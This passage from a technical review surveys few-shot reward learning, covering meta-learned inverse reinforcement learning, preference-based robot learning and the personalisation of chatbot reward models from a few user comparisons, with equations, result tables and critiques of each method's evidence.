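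However, MandRIL's advantage over training from scratch is small, and it may be smaller than the published totals suggest. The other rows of the results table imply that about 68% of the tasks were navigation. With that mix, MandRIL's scores for carrying and navigation average about 80%, not the published 82.6%, and its lead shrinks from six points to between three and four. Similarly, for new tasks in familiar houses, the published total is 77.3%, but the scores for the two task types average about 72%. The gain is mostly in carrying, where an eight-point lead amounts to four or five of the roughly 55 such tasks in unseen houses.

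Xu and colleagues explain why training from scratch performed so well. It had only five demonstrations, but solving for a policy requires a reward for every state, so training used images of every view in the house, about 2,258 on average. These images were often varied enough for the model to learn useful visual features.

### Pulling rewards towards a shared average

Gleave and Habryka use source tasks in a simpler way. They learn the weights θᵢ of all tasks together and add a penalty for straying from their average θ̄:

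$$L_i = -\log p(\text{demonstrations of task } i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_i - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The penalty has the same form as in implicit MAML, but it pulls each task's weights towards the average across tasks instead of a meta-learned starting point. The method therefore needs no outer loop that differentiates through the policy solution.

They tested it on a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One reward function favoured silver, one gold and one both, and all three were identical for the other materials. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two reward functions and between 1 and 100 for the third, the target. With two target demonstrations it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run it needed only one. Learning from the target demonstrations alone took at least 50, and some runs still ended with negative total reward after 100.

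Pooling all the demonstrations worked for the reward function that favoured both metals, because the best policy for either metal alone is also nearly optimal when both are favoured. For the other two reward functions, pooling never produced a positive total reward. Source demonstrations alone were not enough for these two either, so the one or two target demonstrations mattered.

The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered most when demonstrations were scarcest. Both λ = 0.01 and λ = 1 gave results that varied widely from run to run, while λ = 0.1 was the most reliable. With 20 demonstrations, all three values gave near-optimal results.

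The method assumes that most tasks lie close to one average. If half the experts want gold and half want to avoid it, the average matches neither group. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) contrasts this assumption with earlier work that sorts demonstrations into clusters and fits a separate reward to each. Transfer was also easier in the grid than in SpriteWorld, because the learner stored a separate reward for each square and the map was the same in every task. It could carry over the fact that a certain square was bad without learning to recognise lava, but that knowledge would be useless on a new map.

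### Replacing exact solutions with a discriminator

For robots with continuous movements, researchers usually replace the exact policy solution with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or from the policy. The discriminator's estimate for the expert is

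$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability with which the policy picks that action and *f* is the learned reward. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and training the policy to earn more of *f*. Because the policy supplies sample trajectories, the program needs a simulator but no list of states or transition probabilities.

Gleave and Habryka combined AIRL with Reptile. They did not reuse their penalty, because a small change to one weight of a neural network can alter the reward greatly, while a large change to another may hardly matter. They tested the combination on a car in a valley with a flag on each side, where touching the correct flag earned 100 points and touching the other lost 100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, AIRL learned the task from a handful of demonstrations even without meta-learning.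 When the side changed from run to run, AIRL failed even with 100 demonstrations of a single task. Reptile then failed too, because it can only learn from inner loops that make progress.

They also found that the learned reward often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it. Even when that policy performed well, a new policy trained on the same reward failed from most random starting points, which is a serious weakness if the reward is meant to be transferred.

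### Inferring the task from a demonstration

PEMIRL, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, keeps AIRL but drops the inner loop. It describes each task by a short list of numbers *m*, which might come to represent the position of a goal. One network infers *m* from a demonstration, and the reward *f*(*s*, *a*, *m*) and the policy both take *m* as an input. Meta-training repeats these steps:

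1. Draw demonstrations from the source tasks and infer *m* for each.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with that *m* held fixed.
3. Update the discriminator, and with it the reward, to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's.
4. Update the inference network and the reward so that *m* can be recovered from the policy's trajectories.
5. Train the policy on the new reward.

On a target task, the network infers *m* from one demonstration. The inferred *m* determines the reward function, which can then be used to train a new policy.

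Step 4 increases the mutual information between *m* and the behaviour, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Without this step, the reward could be the same for every value of *m*, a compromise between tasks. In a maze test, removing the mutual-information term lowered the return from −14 to −39.

PEMIRL does not need task labels for the demonstrations, which is an advantage over MandRIL. However, it assumes that the tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics during meta-training, and it needs a simulator to run the policy. It also fixes the ways rewards can vary, because after meta-training a new demonstration changes only *m*, whereas MandRIL can still adjust every weight of the network.

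Yu and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward still worked when the environment changed. In the maze, they gave one demonstration of a new goal and then moved the barrier to the other side. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The returns were:

| | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
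| New policy trained on a single-reward AIRL model | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The reward transferred, but the policy did not. The maze result is more relevant to few-demonstration learning because the goals were new and meta-training covered 100 tasks. The robot had only two tasks, walking forward and backward, so that test mainly shows transfer to a changed body. PEMIRL's reward network also includes a separate potential-based shaping term, as in AIRL, which can absorb shaping that would otherwise distort the reward after such a change.

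Even with a single demonstration, the whole process requires a lot of simulation. For the maze, meta-training took 32 million simulation steps, and training the new policy took another 5.4 million, compared with 4 million using the true reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to large populations, such as taxi drivers with different preferences.

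In *SMILe*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel also give the networks the demonstrations as input. The discriminator learns to summarise them, and the policy receives the summary. They object that the Reptile version has to optimise a discriminator and a policy again for every task, including the target. SMILe's policy can attempt a new task as soon as it has a demonstration. Unlike PEMIRL, SMILe needs the source demonstrations to be grouped by task, but it can learn from recordings of states without the expert's actions.

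In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to match the speed shown in up to four demonstrations, with target speeds between 0.05 and 2.95. After meta-training on four demonstrations per source task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average. A meta-learned policy that copied actions missed by 0.93, or by 0.47 when meta-trained on 64 demonstrations per task. In another test, the tasks differed in the physics of a walking robot. With one demonstration, SMILe closed about 71% of the gap between a policy trained on the standard robot and an expert trained for each variant, while the copying policy did worse than that standard policy. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues evaluated only SMILe's policy, and did not test whether its discriminator would work as a reward for training a new one.

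MandRIL, PEMIRL and SMILe all assume competent experts. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes that meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning does not directly handle arbitrarily poor demonstrations. It instead trains a network on source behaviour paired with known rewards, so that the network learns what people's mistakes or gestures imply about their goals. This method requires reward labels for the source tasks, and people must behave the same way on the target task.

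### Doing without the source environments

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning needs access to the source environments as well as the source demonstrations. MandRIL has to solve for policies there, and PEMIRL and SMILe have to run theirs. A laboratory may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but no way to recreate the furniture. Their method, MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), uses source demonstrations, a few target demonstrations and practice in the target environment only. Its reward has two parts:

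$$R(s,a,s') = d(s,a) + \lambda\,[\,p(s) - p(s')\,]$$

The first part, *d*, is a discriminator that takes a demonstration as an extra input and estimates whether a state and action fit the demonstrated task. Its positive examples pair a demonstration with expert behaviour from the same task, while its negative examples pair one with expert behaviour from other tasks or with the learner's own behaviour. The discriminator is the part that transfers knowledge from the source tasks.

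The second part rewards the robot for getting closer to states that the expert visited. The function *p* estimates how many steps away those states are. Training sets *p* to zero at the expert's states and pushes it up everywhere else, on the condition that it may drop by at most ζ in a single step:

$$p(s) \le p(s') + \zeta$$

The shortest observed route back to an expert state therefore sets an upper limit on *p*. Liu and Zhang set ζ to 0.001 and λ to 100, so a state 40 steps away has a *p* of at most about 0.04, and each step back earns about 0.1. So a robot that drops a block still gets useful feedback, even if *d* is near zero for every action it tries. If *p* stays fixed and there is no discounting, the second part adds up to λ times the difference between *p* at the start and at the end of a run, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly leaving the expert's states and returning. The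 terms in potential-based shaping cancel in the same way.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven manipulation tasks in which the positions of the arm, table and objects varied. Each source task had 200 demonstrations, and each target task had 2 to 25. MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average. This was 24.7 points above the average obtained by taking the best competitor for each task, and no single competitor averaged more than 40.7%. MPG came first on eight of the nine tasks, though some results were uncertain. On locking a door, for example, it scored 57.6% ± 32 points, against 52.0% for the runner-up.

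These results are limited evidence about how MPG compares with meta-learning in general, because the only meta-learning method among the nine competitors was PEMIRL, which averaged 11.0%. Liu and Zhang did not test MandRIL or SMILe. They attribute PEMIRL's low score to the amount of training that meta-training requires, since total training was fixed, and they acknowledge that meta-learning aims at rapid adaptation to many tasks, while MPG learns one. PEMIRL was also at a disadvantage because the other methods began with a policy that already imitated the target demonstrations, which its design did not allow, and because the manipulation tasks differed in their dynamics, which PEMIRL assumes are the same across tasks. The comparison supports MPG for a single target task with limited simulation, but meta-training might still be worthwhile if many later tasks could use it.

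MPG loses part of the usefulness of a learned reward, because its reward changes along with the policy during training and, Liu and Zhang state, can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. MPG also still needs a lot of practice in the target environment. Its advantage was much smaller when the target task had 200 demonstrations. It averaged 85% on five tasks, against 70% for three standard methods.

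If the environment provides a success signal, one demonstration may be enough to learn a task without inferring a reward. *OneDemo* (2026) divides a successful recording into segments and uses the success signal to learn when each should start and end and how to shift it to match the objects. It averaged a 92.7% success rate on 15 simulated manipulation tasks, and learning the timing alone accounted for most of the improvement. The robot does not react to what it observes within a segment, so the method works best when new versions of a task need only small changes to the recording.

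## Adapting a reward function from comparisons in robot control

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so learning a robot task from comparisons alone takes many of them. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning reduces the number by starting from a reward model trained with MAML. The robot practises while the answers come in, so the reward model and the policy keep changing together.

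### The procedure

The method builds on PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, which alternates between collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy. The clips being compared come from the robot's own practice, and a robot that moves at random produces clips that nobody can usefully judge. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase without labels, in which the agent earns reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. After every update of the reward model, PEBBLE also recomputes the reward of each stored step. The agent can then keep learning from old experience, because the recorded movements remain accurate when their rewards change.

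Hejna and Sadigh keep the recomputed rewards but replace the exploration phase with source tasks:

1. Build the source comparisons. Scripted experts perform the ten source tasks with random noise added to their actions. For each variation of a task there are 15 runs by the right expert, 25 by experts for other variations, 10 by experts for other tasks and 2 random runs. A program draws pairs of 25-step clips and marks the one with the higher external reward.
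2. Meta-train three reward networks on these comparisons with MAML.
3. Let the policy practise on the target task, and pause every 5,000 steps to collect 8 to 20 answers about clips from that practice.
4. Pick the first batch of pairs at random. For later batches, draw ten times as many pairs as needed and keep those on which the three networks' predictions differ most, measured by their standard deviation.
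5. Reset the networks to their meta-trained weights and adapt them to all the answers so far.
6. Score stored steps with the new reward model as the policy trains on them, and return to step 3.

Step 1 needs known rewards for the source tasks. If only their policies are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest counting a clip from a task's own policy as better than a clip from another task's policy.

### Why the networks start over each round

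MAML prepares only the network's initial weights for fast adaptation, not the weights it reaches after several rounds of fine-tuning. Early answers compare failed attempts, such as two arms at different distances from a handle, and a network that fits only those answers may end up with weights that make it harder to learn about pulling. Resetting the network to its initial weights lets it fit early and late answers together, so their order no longer matters.

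Resetting also preserves the influence of the source tasks. In the earlier one-parameter example, each gradient step leaves 90% of the distance to the best fit, so five steps from the meta-trained weights leave 59%. A budget of 200 comparisons in batches of eight takes 25 rounds. Without resets, fine-tuning would take 125 steps in total and leave about two millionths of the original distance.

Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a variant that starts from the meta-trained weights and then continues training without resetting. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method on manipulation tasks, and about as well as the full method on a simulated running task. The variant also replaced MAML's inner loop and its learned step sizes with a standard optimiser, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of resetting.

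### Results with simulated labels

Hejna and Sadigh's experiments differ in who answered the comparisons and where the policy ran:

| Test | Labels on the target task | Comparisons | Where the policy ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six manipulation tasks | Simulated | 200–2,500 | Simulation |
| Running at a set speed | Simulated | 250–1,000 | Simulation |
| Point mass, two-joint arm, window, door | Human | 36–100 | Simulation |
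| Reaching and pushing with a Franka arm | Simulated | 200–2,000 | Real arm |

No test combined human labels with a real robot.

The six manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and were not used in meta-training. The budgets were one-twentieth of the largest that Lee and colleagues had used for PEBBLE: 200 comparisons each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. On every task except button pressing, few-shot preference learning produced a final policy that matched one trained directly on the external reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same budgets and needed 20 times as many comparisons to reach a similar level. Halving the budget for few-shot preference learning made little difference to its results on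 three of the tasks.

These results show that source data can replace about 95% of the target comparisons. They are weaker evidence that MAML itself helps, because Hejna and Sadigh did not test a reward model pre-trained by ordinary joint training. They also ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase, though they report that it made little difference on manipulation tasks.

In the running task, a simulated two-legged runner had to hold a speed of 1.5 metres per second after meta-training on ten other speeds. The method converged after around 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000. The runner's speed can't be judged from a single snapshot, so the method is not limited to tasks where the robot has to reach a goal state.

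### Tests with people

One expert, familiar with both preference learning and the benchmarks, supplied the human labels for all four tasks in the table. The budget per policy was 36 answers for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for a two-joint arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The expert trained four policies at a time, two with few-shot preference learning and two with PEBBLE. Collecting the answers for each task took between 22 minutes and about an hour, including waiting time. For window closing, few-shot preference learning worked and PEBBLE failed completely.

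Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the two-joint arm task. Few-shot preference learning beat PEBBLE for every person. Its results began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the external reward, but four people are too few to establish that threshold precisely.

The door-closing task showed a disadvantage of using source data. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made real progress on this task without any source data. The meta-trained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, a behaviour learned from the source tasks. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of over-regularisation, because the prior favoured a harder solution than the task required. They expect training from scratch to do better than adaptation on a task very different from the source tasks.

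### When informative pairs look identical

The human tests also revealed a problem that had not appeared with simulated labels. The person often could not see a difference between the two clips in the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, for example when the clips differed only slightly in the positions of the arm's joints.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose one network gives a slightly raised elbow 0.1 more reward per step and another gives it 0.1 less. Over 25 steps the gap is 2.5 in one direction or the other, so the networks predict probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 for the same answer, even though a person may not notice the raised elbow. The networks also come to agree on obvious differences as they learn, so their remaining disagreements are mostly about subtle ones.

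Hejna and Sadigh let the person skip a pair, although a skip still counted against the budget. In the window and door tasks, they picked the first half of the pairs at random and trained the policy for 10,000 steps between rounds instead of 5,000. Picking pairs at random may do little harm, since in the simulated tests choosing by disagreement clearly helped with the drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. Meta-training also helped by making pairs easier to judge. Late in the window task, the person compared a closed window with an open one under few-shot preference learning, but two similar arm positions under PEBBLE. The meta-trained reward had already drawn the robot towards the window, where its successes and failures were easy to see.

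*S-EPOA* (2024) reports that people's answers matched the external reward less often as the two clips' returns became closer, and that selecting "informative" pairs can make this problem particularly severe. In *DAPPER* (2025), Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues asked five people to judge which of two walking robots better matched a reference video, using 105 pairs. When the robots matched it about equally well, people answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. In this test, similar pairs mostly wasted questions rather than producing wrong answers.

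Several methods now try to predict whether a person can answer a comparison. *CLARIFY* (2025) places clips in a learned space where clearly different ones lie far apart, and uses that space to select pairs from recorded data. Kadokawa and colleagues train a predictor on past "can't decide" answers. They also train a new policy from scratch after each reward update and reward it for behaving in ways that are easy to tell apart from earlier policies. In simulation, their method worked even when the simulated labeller could see only large differences. Under the same condition, methods that compared clips from a single policy failed within 2,000 comparisons. Training policies repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

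Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, tested how much each consideration matters. Their labeller is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input, and it may decline to answer. They multiply a pair's expected information gain by the predicted chance of getting an answer. On drawer opening, the selection rules gave these success rates:

| Selection rule | Success |
|---|---|
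| Random | 14.0% |
| Information gain only | 21.0% |
| Chance of an answer only | 69.7% |
| Both | 80.7% |

The results varied by 13 to 24 points between runs, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is much larger. Wu and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeller that declined to answer or erred more often on similar clips, at rates fitted to the behaviour of five vision-language models. The effect could be larger or smaller with people. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) still uses disagreement without such a correction, showing a person only the pairs on which an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold.

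### The Franka arm

In the real-robot test, a Franka arm had to move its hand, or push a block, to a goal that only the reward model specified. Hejna and Sadigh used simulated labels and trained the policies in simulation before transferring them to the arm. The average final distances from the goal were:

| Task | Few-shot preference learning | PEBBLE | Success radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, goal 1 | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
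| Reach, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, goal 1 | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Few-shot preference learning came closer on every goal, but its average distance never fell within the success radius. Its distance on the first pushing goal also varied widely, by 17.5 cm around the average. These distances combine errors in the learned reward with errors from moving a policy out of simulation, so they are a poor measure of the reward model alone.

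### Inferring the task from ten answers

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ANOLE, a method that adapts to a target task without retraining. ANOLE describes each task by five numbers, *z*. During meta-training it learns a policy that takes *z* as an input and a model that predicts, for any *z*, which of two clips a person would prefer. On a target task, it draws candidate values of *z* that resemble those of the source tasks, collects comparisons, and runs the policy with the candidate whose predicted preferences contradict the fewest answers.

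This resembles a game of twenty questions in which some answers are false. If every answer were correct, the best question would split the remaining candidates in half, and each answer would eliminate one half. With errors, a single wrong answer could eliminate the true task. ANOLE therefore gives each candidate a weight that shrinks with every contradiction. With a budget of *K* questions, at most *E* wrong answers and *k* questions already asked, the weight of a candidate that contradicts *e* answers is

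$$v(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

The weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out if *z* is the true task and at most *E* answers are wrong. It is zero once *e* exceeds *E*. The sum of the weights over all candidates is called Berlekamp's volume, after the information theorist who introduced it in 1968. For each pair of clips, ANOLE computes the volume that would remain after each possible answer, and it asks about the pair for which the larger of the two volumes is smallest. In practice, it searches 100 random pairs.

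Ren and colleagues allow ten questions and two errors. Each candidate then starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so the pool of 18 candidates has a total weight of 1,008. After one answer, a candidate consistent with it has a weight of 46, and one that contradicts it has a weight of 10. A question that splits the pool 9 to 9 leaves a total of 504 whatever the answer. A 12 to 6 split could leave 612, so ANOLE selects the even split. A candidate with one contradiction stays in the pool but has less weight in later questions.

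Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated walking and running tasks that differed in target direction, speed or location. With ten answers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, ANOLE outperformed random questions and a greedy search that chose each question after ruling out every candidate that contradicted an earlier answer. The greedy search did equally well when all answers were correct, so ANOLE's advantage over it came from tolerating errors. That tolerance is limited, since at a 20% error rate ten answers contain more than two errors about 32% of the time.

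ANOLE also worked with human answers on three tasks, using 200 answers for each. Only 6.2% of the answers were wrong, but the people answering saw simple plots of the robot's path and the goal direction, which are easier to judge than videos.

ANOLE uses only ten answers, far fewer than few-shot preference learning, but it solves a narrower problem. It selects from behaviours that its policy has already learned, and it assumes that the target task has the same physics as the source tasks and differs only in its reward. Few-shot preference learning can change the reward network and train a new policy, but it needs more answers and much more practice.

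### Labels from vision-language models

Since 2025, several methods have used vision-language models in place of some or all of the human labels. The general knowledge these models gained in training partly replaces what would otherwise be learned from source tasks.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small model that measures how well an image matches a written task description. The model scores every frame of two clips, and the method provisionally labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. It then checks this label against the current reward model. It accepts the label if it is plausible under the reward model, reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below 0.1%, and otherwise treats it as uncertain. Only uncertain pairs can go to a more reliable labeller, whose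 answers also improve the image-matching model.

On eight Meta-World tasks, this matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier version of the approach, had halved the number on five tasks. Ghosh and colleagues also carried the improved image-matching model from one task to a related one, such as from opening a door to opening a drawer. In the best case, this matched PEBBLE with 2,500 labels on the new task instead of 25,000. This tenfold reduction is smaller than the twentyfold one that Hejna and Sadigh achieved, but it required one source task instead of ten. The benchmark was modest, because Ghosh and colleagues set PEBBLE's budget at the smallest number of labels they found that gave a success rate above 50%. They report no tests with human labellers.

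Other methods use no human comparisons. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) train a preference model on video and language without human labels, then use it to label comparisons for unfamiliar manipulation tasks. In Wu and colleagues' method, a large vision-language model makes every comparison and also writes a rough reward function in code to guide early practice. The method succeeded in 88.9% of attempts across six Meta-World tasks, against 65.1% for an earlier method that also used a vision-language model as labeller. A real two-armed robot, using its left arm, learned three tasks from 500 to 720 automatic comparisons each, although a person had to put the objects back after every attempt. These models also have trouble comparing similar clips. When two frames from a recording were at most five frames apart, five models gave no preference 76% of the time and were right in only 62%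 of the remaining cases. When the frames were more than 30 apart, the models gave no preference 28% of the time and were otherwise almost always right.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in replacing target labels with source data. It trains one reward model on more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. A program can create many of the comparisons without a labeller by pairing a success with a failure, the right task with the wrong one, or a video with a partly reversed copy. Training with this reward for at most 45 minutes, without any labels from the target task, raised a real arm's success rate from 20% to 85%. The arm started with a capable general-purpose policy, so the reward only had to improve existing skills.

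The model is also a good starting point for further training, even though Liang and colleagues used ordinary joint training instead of MAML. Fine-tuning it on 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures raised the correlation between its rankings of attempts and the true order from 0.44 to 0.80. The underlying vision-language model reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning. But Hejna and Sadigh's human tests used far fewer than 11,000 labels, so it remains unclear how well such a model would adapt from a hundred answers.

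## Adapting a small set of weights to a new person

A chatbot user may supply only a handful of comparisons, and the reward models that score chatbot responses often have billions of parameters. Several methods therefore leave nearly all of those parameters alone when a new person arrives. They learn a few reward functions that everybody shares, and for each person they fit only how much each function counts:

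$$r_h(x, y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{h,K}\,\phi_K(x, y)$$

The functions φ₁ to φ_K score a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the numbers *w* are person *h*'s weights. The earlier chatbot example had the same form, but with two hand-picked features, thoroughness and plain language. Here a network learns the functions from source users' choices, so nobody has to name what they measure.

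*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which a single reward function fails. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the majority's favourite disappoints 49% of people. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. Learning separate weights for each person can satisfy both groups.

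### Why the weights are easy to fit

For one comparison, write Δ for the preferred response's scores on the shared functions minus the rejected response's scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta}\right)$$

This is logistic regression with the personal weights as the only unknowns. The second derivative of the loss is *P*(1 − *P*)ΔΔᵀ, where *P* is the predicted probability of the choice. It is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex however many comparisons are added. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, as it can when it adjusts a whole neural network.

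Convexity also limits the benefit of a meta-learned starting point. If the labels determine a single best set of weights, training to convergence finds it from any starting point. The starting point matters only when training stops early or when the labels don't determine a single best set.

A few labels usually don't determine the weights. Two comparisons, for example, can't determine eight weights. Even with one comparison and one weight, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows and never reaches a minimum. Each method therefore needs a way to limit the weights, such as a penalty, a fixed total or early stopping.

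Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, use the same kind of reward without source users. They take a general-purpose text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a response, and fit personal weights on those numbers. Their method tracks all the weights that fit the user's answers nearly as well as the best ones. The version with a mathematical guarantee needs too many questions, so the practical version treats every answer as certain and discards all weights that contradict it. This is much faster but, unlike ANOLE's weighting, does not allow for mistaken answers.

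### Reward Feature Models

Barreto and colleagues' Reward Feature Model starts from a language model and replaces its final layer with *K* outputs, one per shared function. During training, each source user has their own set of weights, which gradient descent adjusts together with the network. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only that person's weights change.

Their theory concerns how to spend the budget for source data. Suppose *m* people each judge *n* pairs. For any fixed model, with probability 1 − δ, the loss on these data differs from the loss over the whole population by at most

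$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

*V*_within measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair for one person, and *V*_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more pairs per person shrinks only the *V*_within term. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *V*_within is 0.05 and *V*_between is 0.01, then 100 people judging 100 pairs each give a bound of 0.043 at 95% confidence. Unlimited pairs from the same 100 people would lower the bound only to 0.042, whereas spreading the original 10,000 judgements over 1,000 people lowers it to 0.012.

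This agrees with the bound of Yin and colleagues, in which extra source tasks help more than extra examples per task. Taken literally, the formula favours a single judgement from each of 10,000 people. A Reward Feature Model could not learn much about a person's weights from one judgement, so in practice each person has to give more than one.

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues invented users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model never saw these features and had to learn its own. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model worked no better than using a model without personalisation, which suggests that training has to distinguish between the source users when learning the shared functions. Two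 large language models, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, performed at chance.

With simulated users, 30 comparisons were enough for good adaptation, and more helped only slightly. The claim that a few dozen comparisons can personalise a reward model is based on this result, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated users never made mistakes and their tastes were exact weighted sums. A more realistic test used publicly available reward models as users, with each in turn serving as the new user and providing 50 comparisons. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. This test included only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority.

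### LoRe and PAL

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same design, derived from recommender systems. Users' rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for every possible response. If users' tastes overlap, each row is approximately a weighted mixture of a few basic rows. Such a table is called low-rank, hence the method's name. The full table would be impossibly large, so LoRe computes the basic rewards from an embedding of 4,096 numbers produced by an existing reward model, and only one linear layer on top of this embedding needs training.

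LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, which stops them from growing without limit. Because the weights can't be negative, LoRe needs a shared function that favours short answers to represent a user who dislikes long ones.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places responses in a feature space and assumes that each person has an ideal point there and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. The method learns several prototype points from source users and places a new person at a weighted average of them. In one version, the prototypes are fixed and a neural network transforms the averaged point before the method measures distances, so fitting the weights is no longer guaranteed to be convex. In the other version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum, as in LoRe.

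More prototypes allow finer distinctions but need more labels per person. In simulations, Chen, Rege and colleagues found that modelling diverse tastes reduced accuracy when each user supplied too few comparisons.

### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), from Cai and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum and uses MAML to learn the starting weights. The inner loop takes MAML's usual gradient step, but it changes only a person's weights, starting from the shared weights *w*₀. The outer loop then measures each person's loss *L*ᵢ on the held-out set, using the adapted weights, and updates both the starting weights and the shared functions:

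$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \beta\,\nabla_{w_0} J, \qquad \phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k - \beta\,\nabla_{\phi_k} J$$

In plain MAML, *J* would be the sum of the held-out losses. MRM instead gives more weight to people whom the model still predicts badly after adaptation:

$$J = \sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set the threshold τ to the median loss in each batch and γ to 0.5. If two people have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, the median is 0.7, and their losses are multiplied by 0.60 and 0.40, respectively.

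This is a mild preference for hard cases, and stronger versions worked less well. Setting the threshold to single out the hardest tenth of users lowered overall accuracy without helping those users. Increasing the batch size from two users to eight improved accuracy for the worst-served tenth but lowered it overall, and the main experiments used two.

MRM needs very few personal parameters. Cai and colleagues used two shared functions because two worked slightly better than one, and adding more made little difference. Multiplying both of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores higher, so for predicting choices, MRM describes each person by little more than the relative weight of the two functions.

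The published settings suggest that even this balance may barely change. For PRISM, the inner loop takes one step with Adam, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Unless the starting weights are similarly small, everyone ends up with almost the same reward function, and much of MRM's advantage would have to come from better shared functions. But accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, which is evidence that the personal labels have some effect.

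### The PRISM and Reddit tests

Bose and colleagues devised the two tests that later work adopted. In both, half the people are source users and half are new to the model. On PRISM, each group has 643 people, and Bose and colleagues count fewer than four examples per person for training or adaptation. MRM's meta-training uses only 10% of these examples for adaptation, so its adaptation sets could contain at most one comparison.

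The second test uses Reddit TLDR, a dataset in which paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. It has only 40 workers, but each judged thousands of pairs. The 20 source workers contribute 100 or 150 comparisons each, and the 20 new workers contribute 50 each for adaptation.

Reddit TLDR is an odd test of personal taste because, as Chen, Rege and colleagues point out, the workers followed a strict rubric and the project kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers. In their experiment, PAL's accuracy for new workers, before any adaptation, was 59.2% with one prototype, 59.5% with five and 59.2% with ten. Either the workers' preferences hardly differed, or PAL could not detect the differences.

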